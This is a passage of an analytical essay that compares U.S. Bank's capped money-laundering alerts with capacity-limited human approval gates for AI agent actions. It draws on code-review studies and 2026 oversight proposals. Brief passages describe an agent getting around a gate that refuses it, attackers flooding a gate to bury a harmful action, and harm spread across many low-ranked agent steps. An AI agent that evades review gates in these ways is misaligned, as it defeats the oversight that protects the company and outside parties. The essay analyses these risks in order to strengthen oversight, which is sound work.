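FinCEN and the Justice Department objected that U.S. Bank suppressed alerts, employed too few people and ignored what its tests had found. None of their findings concerned the order in which investigators worked, and they did not object to Security Blanket's putting the highest-scoring customers first. That isn't formal approval of ranking, but a bank that reviews its most serious alerts first and eventually reviews the rest has done nothing that either agency penalised.

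If a bank ranks its alerts without capping them, the low-ranked ones stay in the queue. Managers can see how many are waiting and how old they are, and an auditor can ask why. U.S. Bank's system never generated the alerts beyond its caps, so there was no backlog, and only the below-threshold tests revealed what was missing. When the bank ended those tests, it removed the main evidence that the team was too small.

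Keeping alerts in a queue doesn't help if nobody reviews them. A bank generally has 30 days to file a report after it first detects the facts that may call for one. According to IBTimes UK, the Treasury complained in the Bank of America case that suspicious activity had gone uninvestigated for so long that the eventual reports were of limited use. A team can let low-ranked alerts wait through a busy week, but if the queue keeps growing, the lowest-ranked alerts go unreviewed, as they would under a cap.

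In an invented example, two banks use the same ranking and have the same budget. Each reviews 500 alerts a month and leaves 1,000 unreviewed. The first bank samples the unreviewed alerts every month, finds that about one in 300 would have led to a report, and has a written plan to add reviews if the rate reaches one in 100. The second finds that half of its unreviewed alerts would have led to a report and stops sampling, which puts it in U.S. Bank's position. The first bank still misses about three reports a month, and no rule clearly excuses those misses, but it can show that it based its limit on risk and would respond to bad results.

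### The case for leaving low-risk alerts alone

Banks can reasonably argue that they should not have to investigate everything their systems flag. Even in U.S. Bank's look-back, which concentrated on known weaknesses, about 22,000 of the 24,179 alerts led to no report. Investigators who spend most of their time closing harmless alerts take longer to reach the serious ones and may become worse at recognising them. A bank that lowered every cutoff until it missed nothing would have to hire many more investigators to produce very few additional reports.

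A bank is badly placed to decide how many reviews are worth paying for. It often bears the loss when it misses a card fraud, but most of the harm from missed money laundering falls on other people, so a money-laundering review may be worth almost nothing to the bank. Penalties partly correct this. According to the complaint, the maximum civil penalty for each report that a bank wilfully fails to file is $25,000 or the amount of the transaction (up to $100,000), whichever is greater. If the government had been certain to find out and had always imposed the maximum, each unreviewed alert with a 50% chance of leading to a report would have carried an expected penalty of at least $12,500, far more than a review is likely to cost. Neither was likely, and a bank that expected to keep its alert caps secret would have put the expected penalty much lower.

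A bank can't use such a calculation to decide that a $6,000 transaction is too small to be worth an investigator's time, because the law requires it to report transactions of $5,000 or more if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that they are suspicious. But the law doesn't require a bank to review every transaction by hand, and regulators are now trying to settle how far it may go in neglecting low risks.

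### The 2026 proposals

In April 2026, FinCEN proposed a rule, *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), that would expressly require banks to direct more attention and resources to higher-risk customers and activities than to lower-risk ones. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains that the rule is intended to keep supervisors from criticising a bank solely for moving resources away from low-risk areas, provided that the bank bases the move on reasonably designed risk assessments and controls. Examiners also could not substitute their own subjective judgement for a bank's reasonable decisions, according to a FinCEN fact sheet (2026).

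FinCEN accepts much of the banks' argument and acknowledges that no bank can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction, as National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) notes. But it would still consider it a material failure if a bank consistently did not carry out its controls because of inadequate resources, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN Proposes Fundamental Reform Of AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026). Independent testers would also have to check whether the bank gave its programme enough resources for the risks it identified.

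U.S. Bank's caps would probably still fail under these rules, because they excluded accounts with high risk scores and the bank knew that many of the excluded alerts should have led to reports. A bank with good evidence that its unreviewed alerts rarely matter would be safer than it is now. Cases between these two are harder, such as one where 5% of the unreviewed alerts would lead to reports. The published summaries don't include a rate above which an area is no longer low-risk, and examiners who had to defer to the bank's judgement might find such a case difficult to challenge. The outcome would then depend more on the bank's own tests, which U.S. Bank was free to stop.

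The Federal Reserve published a matching proposal in July 2026, under which it would concentrate enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). The new programme requirements were still proposals in late October, and FinCEN's version would take effect 12 months after the agency issued a final rule. Until then, banks remain under the existing rules, which FinCEN enforced against Bank of America in October.

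## Capacity limits on the review of AI agent actions

U.S. Bank's alerts outgrew its investigators over several years, but a company that runs AI agents can exceed its reviewers' capacity in a week because it can double the number of agents without hiring anyone. However, the company can also hold an agent's action at the approval gate, refuse it, or slow the agents down. Whether a capacity limit is sound depends largely on which of these the company does.

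### How a capacity-limited gate works

A capacity-limited gate needs a plan for days when more actions reach it than people can review:

1. Rules or a classifier pick out the mandatory review class. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* keeps human review for actions that are high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or low-confidence.
2. The gate ranks all other actions by the value of a review.
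3. People review the mandatory actions, then work down the ranking until their capacity runs out.
4. An overflow rule determines what happens to the rest.

In practice, agents usually propose actions one at a time, so the second and third steps need a cutoff that moves with the queue.

Suppose a company's agents propose 2,000 actions a day, of which 3% are mandatory, and people can review 150. (The figures are invented, as are those in the later examples about this company.)

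| | Ordinary day | Doubled volume | Tripled volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions proposed | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Mandatory reviews | 60 | 120 | 180 |
| Reviews left for other actions | 90 | 30 | 0 |
| Other actions | 1,940 | 3,880 | 5,820 |
| Share of other actions reviewed | 4.6% | 0.8% | 0% |

When the volume doubles, coverage of the non-mandatory actions falls sixfold, with no change to the rules. Mandatory reviews increase with the volume, which leaves less of the fixed review capacity for other actions. The share of all actions that people review understates this fall because it only halves, from 7.5% to 3.75%.

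If the mix of actions stays the same, the doubled list has 180 non-mandatory actions risky enough to have been reviewed the day before. People now review 30 of them, and the overflow rule applies to the other 150.

With $N$ actions a day, a capacity of $K$ reviews and a mandatory share $m$, coverage of the other actions is

$$c = \frac{K - mN}{(1-m)N}$$

It reaches zero when $N = K/m$, which is 5,000 actions here. At 6,000 actions, the 180 mandatory reviews exceed the capacity of 150, so either 30 actions must wait each day or the agents must slow down.

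### What to do with the excess

| Overflow rule | Safety | Delay | Who notices the shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Nothing runs unreviewed, but urgent fixes may come too late | Grows for as long as arrivals exceed capacity | Everyone whose agent is stuck |
| Refuse | Nothing runs unreviewed, unless the agent finds a way around the gate | Little, but some tasks fail | The people who wanted those tasks done |
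| Slow the agents | Coverage stays at the level the company chose | All agent work takes longer | Managers who see output fall |
| Let through | Depends on how well the ranking works | None | Possibly nobody until something goes wrong |

If the 150 excess actions all wait, the backlog grows by a full day's capacity every day. Most actions can wait without harm, but delaying a protective action, such as installing a security fix, can do harm. A request can also go out of date. An agent might ask on Monday to delete a folder that nothing uses, and by Thursday another program may be storing files there. The gate should therefore repeat its checks just before an approved action runs.

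Refusing actions for lack of time keeps the queue short but gives the agent no information about whether the action was dangerous. The agent may try something similar that scores below the cutoff. Refusals can also add to the workload. If half of the 150 refusals lead to a new request that needs review, the reviewers have 75 more requests.

Slowing the agents reduces the number of requests at the source. A company that wants to review at least a share $c$ of its non-mandatory actions can run no more than

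$$N = \frac{K}{m + c(1-m)}$$

actions a day. If it sets the minimum at 2%, the limit is about 3,040. The company can therefore run about half as many actions again as on an ordinary day, but it can't double them unless it hires reviewers. This is close to what *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends. When the load exceeds a reviewer's limit, the system must add delay, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. Letting the excess through is not among the options.

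Letting unreviewed actions through takes the least work and is the fastest rule. It is reasonable for actions that the company can easily undo, particularly if people check a sample afterwards. It is dangerous for actions that can't be undone, such as the simulated Pix payments, which settle when their alerts expire. It also gives an attacker a reason to flood the gate with risky-looking requests, which push a harmful action down the list.

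A company can combine these rules. For example, it could make actions that require review wait, slow the agents when the queue gets long, and let only low-ranked, reversible actions through without review.

Who notices the shortage of reviewers may matter most over time. When actions wait in a queue for review, the people whose work is held up complain, and managers have a reason to hire reviewers. Nobody has much reason to ask for a larger team if the actions beyond review capacity run without review, because the company saves money and its projects finish on time.

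### Output is growing faster than review

The best measurements of review capacity come from code review, where a colleague normally checks a pull request (a proposed set of changes to a program) before it is merged into the main version. A pull request covers finished work instead of a single command, so these measurements are only a rough guide to approval gates.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set a goal of using AI tools to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By the end of the study, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

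| Share of pull requests with | Before | End of study |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests with human comments rose to about 1.7 times its earlier level (3.1 × 21/39), roughly as much as the number of reviewers did. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Each reviewer's capacity for detailed review therefore seems to have been fairly fixed, and most of the extra pull requests received a quick approval or no human review.

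With the same growth, agents at the company in the example would propose 6,200 actions a day. Review would be mandatory for 186 of them, and people could review 225 in total. That would leave 39 reviews for the other 6,014 actions, so coverage of those actions would fall from 4.6% to 0.65% even with 50% more review capacity.

He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is fairly good evidence that a company can send less work to human reviewers without immediate trouble. But most of these changes had an automated review, so the result doesn't support letting changes through with no check. The measures also don't capture outages or code that becomes hard to maintain, and the company's AI label may have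 favoured safer changes.

The company's target counted merged pull requests, so it measured the faster output but not the loss of human review. Late in the study, the company also began approving some changes automatically after an AI review. He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for review coverage and depth as well as output, and to decide in advance which changes may skip human review.

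Open-source projects show a similar but less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined AI-related projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and June 2026, human comments per thousand lines of code fell to 36% of their earlier rate for pull requests with signs of AI use, and to 46% for the rest. Over the same period, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Together, these figures suggest that reviewers write about as many comments as before, spread over nearly three times as much code. This estimate is rough because it multiplies a median by rates calculated across all the code.

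The share of pull requests that received any human review fell much less. It stayed near 80% for pull requests without signs of AI use. For AI-assisted pull requests it was typically about eight percentage points lower, but that gap disappears when contributors are weighted equally. The large fall, from about 50% to below 30%, was among 42 accounts that use automation to submit changes in bulk. In projects that were active throughout, their share fell only to about 40%. Review coverage is therefore falling mainly where a few accounts submit very many changes, as a company's agents are also likely to do.

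Reviewers do not necessarily focus on the riskiest work. In the open-source projects that *On Autopilot?* (2026) studied, most pull requests written with AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors who owned little of the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members. Ranking pull requests by risk would probably have directed more scrutiny to those contributors than to core members.

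### Gates that hold the riskiest changes

Meta has documented gates that rank code changes by risk. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict which changes would cause a severe fault for users. They then used past data to calculate how many of these faults Meta would have caught by holding back the riskiest changes.

| Changes held back | Faults caught, production model | Faults caught, best language model |
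|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| Riskiest 10% | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Riskiest 50% | 84.6% | 88.8% |

Both models are much better than random selection, which would catch 5% of faults by holding 5% of changes. The 5% row is close to the example's 4.6% coverage on an ordinary day, so if agent actions were as hard to rank as code changes, the company's 90 discretionary reviews would reach only about a fifth to a quarter of the serious harm outside the mandatory class. Reviewers would also miss some of the harm in the actions they reviewed.

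Meta used this gate to hold back the riskiest 5% of changes at weekends, when fewer engineers were available to repair faults, and the riskiest 50% during busy periods such as Black Friday. Engineers whose changes were held could wait, reduce the risk or ask managers for an exception.

Meta's newer system, RADAR, uses similar risk scores to approve low-risk code changes without a human reviewer. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that over one year the number of changes per developer rose 51% and the amount of code in each human-submitted change roughly doubled. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and Meta introduced RADAR in response.

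RADAR sets its cutoff as a percentile of risk. By default, a change written by a person can qualify to skip review only if it is among the safest 5%. Changes from automated AI tasks can qualify if they are among the safest 20%, or the safest 50% for tasks with a good record. A task must have caused no production incidents in the past 60 days. Daily caps limit how many of each task's changes can skip review, and Meta excludes some sensitive code, such as code subject to financial-reporting rules.

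After Meta moved the cutoff from the 25th to the 50th percentile, RADAR approved about 60% of the changes it assessed. Adams and colleagues report that these changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. But RADAR selects changes that look safe, so they should cause fewer incidents however people review them. In the 2024 data, the safer half of changes caused 15.4% of severe faults and the riskier half 84.6%, already more than a fivefold difference. A fairer test would be to randomly assign some of the qualifying changes to human reviewers and compare the results.

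A percentile cutoff also doesn't limit the reviewers' workload. If half of all changes skip review and the total doubles in a year, reviewers have twice as many to review. To keep the workload constant, the company would have to let 75% skip review, including changes it had considered too risky the year before.

Other companies are also replacing complete freezes with risk scores. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a large technology company that used to block all code changes during events such as the holiday season and now manages them by risk. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) tested a model that could replace freezes during live broadcasts at Amazon's streaming service. It flagged 78.8% of risky changes, and 92.6% of its flags were correct. The paper suggests that the model would shrink the freezes without compromising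 safety, but the model would have cleared about a fifth of the risky changes, which a complete freeze would have blocked. Faster releases may be worth that loss of safety.

### The case for a limit

Without a limit, reviewers have to spread the same time over more actions. If a review takes four minutes, 150 reviews take ten hours. Spreading those ten hours over all 2,000 actions would leave 18 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to understand a command. A team that spends its time on the 150 most valuable reviews should prevent more harm, if it can identify them.

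Automatic checks can also handle much of the remaining work. Anthropic's classifier blocked far more of the planted dangerous commands than its human testers did. People who receive too many prompts may turn them off, as many Claude Code users have, so a modest limit that they leave in place could be safer than a strict rule.

### The case against a limit

The main objection to a capacity limit is that it lets staffing decisions determine how much risk the company accepts. If a manager freezes hiring while the agents' work grows, reviewers check a smaller share of that work, but nobody asks the manager whether the company should accept more risk. As with money laundering, much of the harm may also fall on people outside the company, such as customers whose personal data an agent leaks.

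Ranking individual actions can also miss what *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls "diffuse causation", in which harm results from many individually reasonable actions and no single step is decisive. For example, one agent might copy customer records to a test folder, and another might later publish the folder. Both actions might rank too low to be reviewed. Reviewing more single actions would not necessarily help, but reviewing some whole tasks might.

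### What fatigue can justify

Tired reviewers miss things, and people often cite this to defend capacity limits. It is a good reason to limit the number of reviews per person, but a much weaker reason to let agent actions beyond that limit run without review.

Suppose the company's doubled workload includes 300 actions that deserve a review, of which ten are harmful. Three reviewers can handle 50 actions each and catch 80% of the harmful ones they see. If they handle 100 each, they catch 50% of the harmful ones. The ranking puts seven of the ten harmful actions in the first 150.

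| Response | Harmful actions stopped | Harmful actions that run | Harmful actions still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people review all 300 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Review 150, let the rest run | 5.6 | 4.4 | 0 |
| Review 150, hold the rest | 5.6 | 1.4 | 3 |
| Hire three more people and review all 300 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Halve the agents' work | 4 | 1 | 0 |

(In the last row, the agents propose only five harmful actions.)

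Fatigue explains why letting half the actions run without review is slightly better than overloading the reviewers, though reviewing everything would be better if overloaded reviewers still caught 60%. But fatigue is not a reason to let actions run instead of holding them, hiring more reviewers or slowing the agents, since these options also keep each reviewer's load at 50. Turan's simulation doesn't compare these options because its guard can only ask the reviewer or let the action run.

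The choice between these options depends on what the extra reviews are worth. Three more reviewers would stop another 2.4 harmful actions a day. If each action would cause $5,000 of damage, the reviewers would prevent $12,000 of damage a day, and the company should clearly hire them or slow the agents. If each would cause $100 of damage, the reviewers would prevent only $240 a day, which would not cover their wages. Letting those actions run is then a sound decision because they do little harm, not because reviewers get tired.

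### Proposals from 2026

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, addresses overload most directly by recommending maximum review loads. It also recommends that organisations track how long requests have been waiting, how long reviewers spend on each one and how often they override the agent. Organisations should also plant known errors among the requests, so they can compare what reviewers catch at their normal workload with what people catch when they have enough time.

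These measures would expose a team that meets its targets by rushing reviews, but they would not stop a company from redefining its risk tiers. The report allows automated rules to handle low-risk, reversible actions, so a company with too few reviewers could classify more actions as low-risk and keep every reviewer within the limit. The load limits therefore need an independent check on which actions go into each tier.

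A different approach, often called graduated autonomy, relaxes approval requirements as agents prove reliable. It has a clear advantage over a plain capacity limit because it reduces review based on evidence about the agents, not a shortage of staff. RADAR similarly gives automated tasks with a clean record a looser cutoff and blocks tasks that have caused incidents.

A good record is hard to establish when the worst failures are rare. By the rule of three, an agent with 300 harmless actions could still do harm as often as about once in every 100. The record also becomes less informative after the company relaxes its reviews, because people check fewer of the agent's actions. If the developer replaces the underlying model, the old record may be of little use in predicting how the new one behaves. Graduated autonomy therefore works best for frequent, reversible actions whose failures show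 up quickly, and it requires people to keep checking a sample of the actions that would otherwise go unreviewed.

RADAR also shows how evidence and convenience can both favor relaxing a cutoff. Meta had data on the safety of automated approvals, but Adams and colleagues say it built the system because the review backlog was growing. A company in that position can ask whether it would have relaxed the cutoff even with plenty of reviewers. If not, its reason was the shortage of reviewers rather than the evidence about safety.

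Mitchell and colleagues question whether people can oversee agents properly under current designs, even when the number of requests is manageable. They point out that users have to pursue a task, judge the agent's steps and foresee the consequences at the same time. They want developers to add pauses at important points and design interfaces that help people regain an understanding of what the agent is doing. They also warn that developers may train later models on people's approvals, so careless approvals could teach an agent that harmful actions are acceptable.

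Their proposals could reduce capacity, because making people pause to think takes time. They also complicate the idea of spending every review on the riskiest action. A reviewer who sees only 30 unusual requests a day may lose track of how the agents normally work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends leaving some decisions to people partly to maintain their skills. Those decisions would seem a waste of reviewers' time if ranked by immediate value.

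Bodkin and colleagues propose audits that test whether people at AI companies understand their work. An independent auditor picks a piece of research or code and asks the people responsible to explain it without AI assistance. If they can't, they must pause the work and any release that depends on it until they fix the problem. The work also stops if the auditor can't assess it, including for lack of time or cooperation.

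Nobody appears to have tried these audits, and people might cram for them. Their main advantage is that the consequence of failing is fixed in advance. Bodkin and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures on how far AI has automated their research and how often people intervene, but that neither company has proposed a level at which those figures would trigger a limit.

### How to detect quiet lowering

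An auditor can check whether a company chose its level of review or drifted into it, for example by looking at the record of changes to the cutoff, including who approved each change and on what evidence. Managers whose projects are stuck in the queue should not be able to loosen the cutoff on their own. At Meta, each organisation within the company can set its own risk thresholds. This lets people who know the code choose a suitable level, but it may also make it easy for a team to clear a backlog by loosening its threshold. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes writing the requirements for human oversight into a specification that software enforces separately from the agents. A company that did this could require a second approval for any change to the specification.

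In the example, coverage fell sixfold although no rule changed, so the company can't judge its oversight only by whether the cutoff stayed the same. It should report coverage of non-mandatory actions separately from the total. It should also report the value of one more review, which it can estimate from the highest-ranked actions that people didn't reach. If agents propose more harmless file searches, coverage falls but the value of one more review stays about the same, so there is little cause for concern. If that value quadruples, the company is leaving much more dangerous actions unreviewed than before.

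Both figures depend on the scores, so the auditor should also check that people still review a random sample from below the cutoff. A sample of 12 takes up 13% of the company's discretionary reviews on an ordinary day and 40% on a day with twice the usual volume. If the company stopped sampling just as the results got worse, as U.S. Bank did, it probably knows that its limit is too low.

The strongest evidence is how the company responded to earlier shortages, when it may have hired reviewers, slowed its agents or loosened the cutoff. The company that He and colleagues studied added reviewers but also moved much of the work to automated review. A written trigger makes the response easier to check. The company in the example could commit to capping its agents at 3,000 actions a day whenever coverage of non-mandatory actions falls below 2%, and to lifting the cap only after it has more reviewers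 or new evidence that the unreviewed actions are harmless. An auditor could then compare the daily counts with the commitment.
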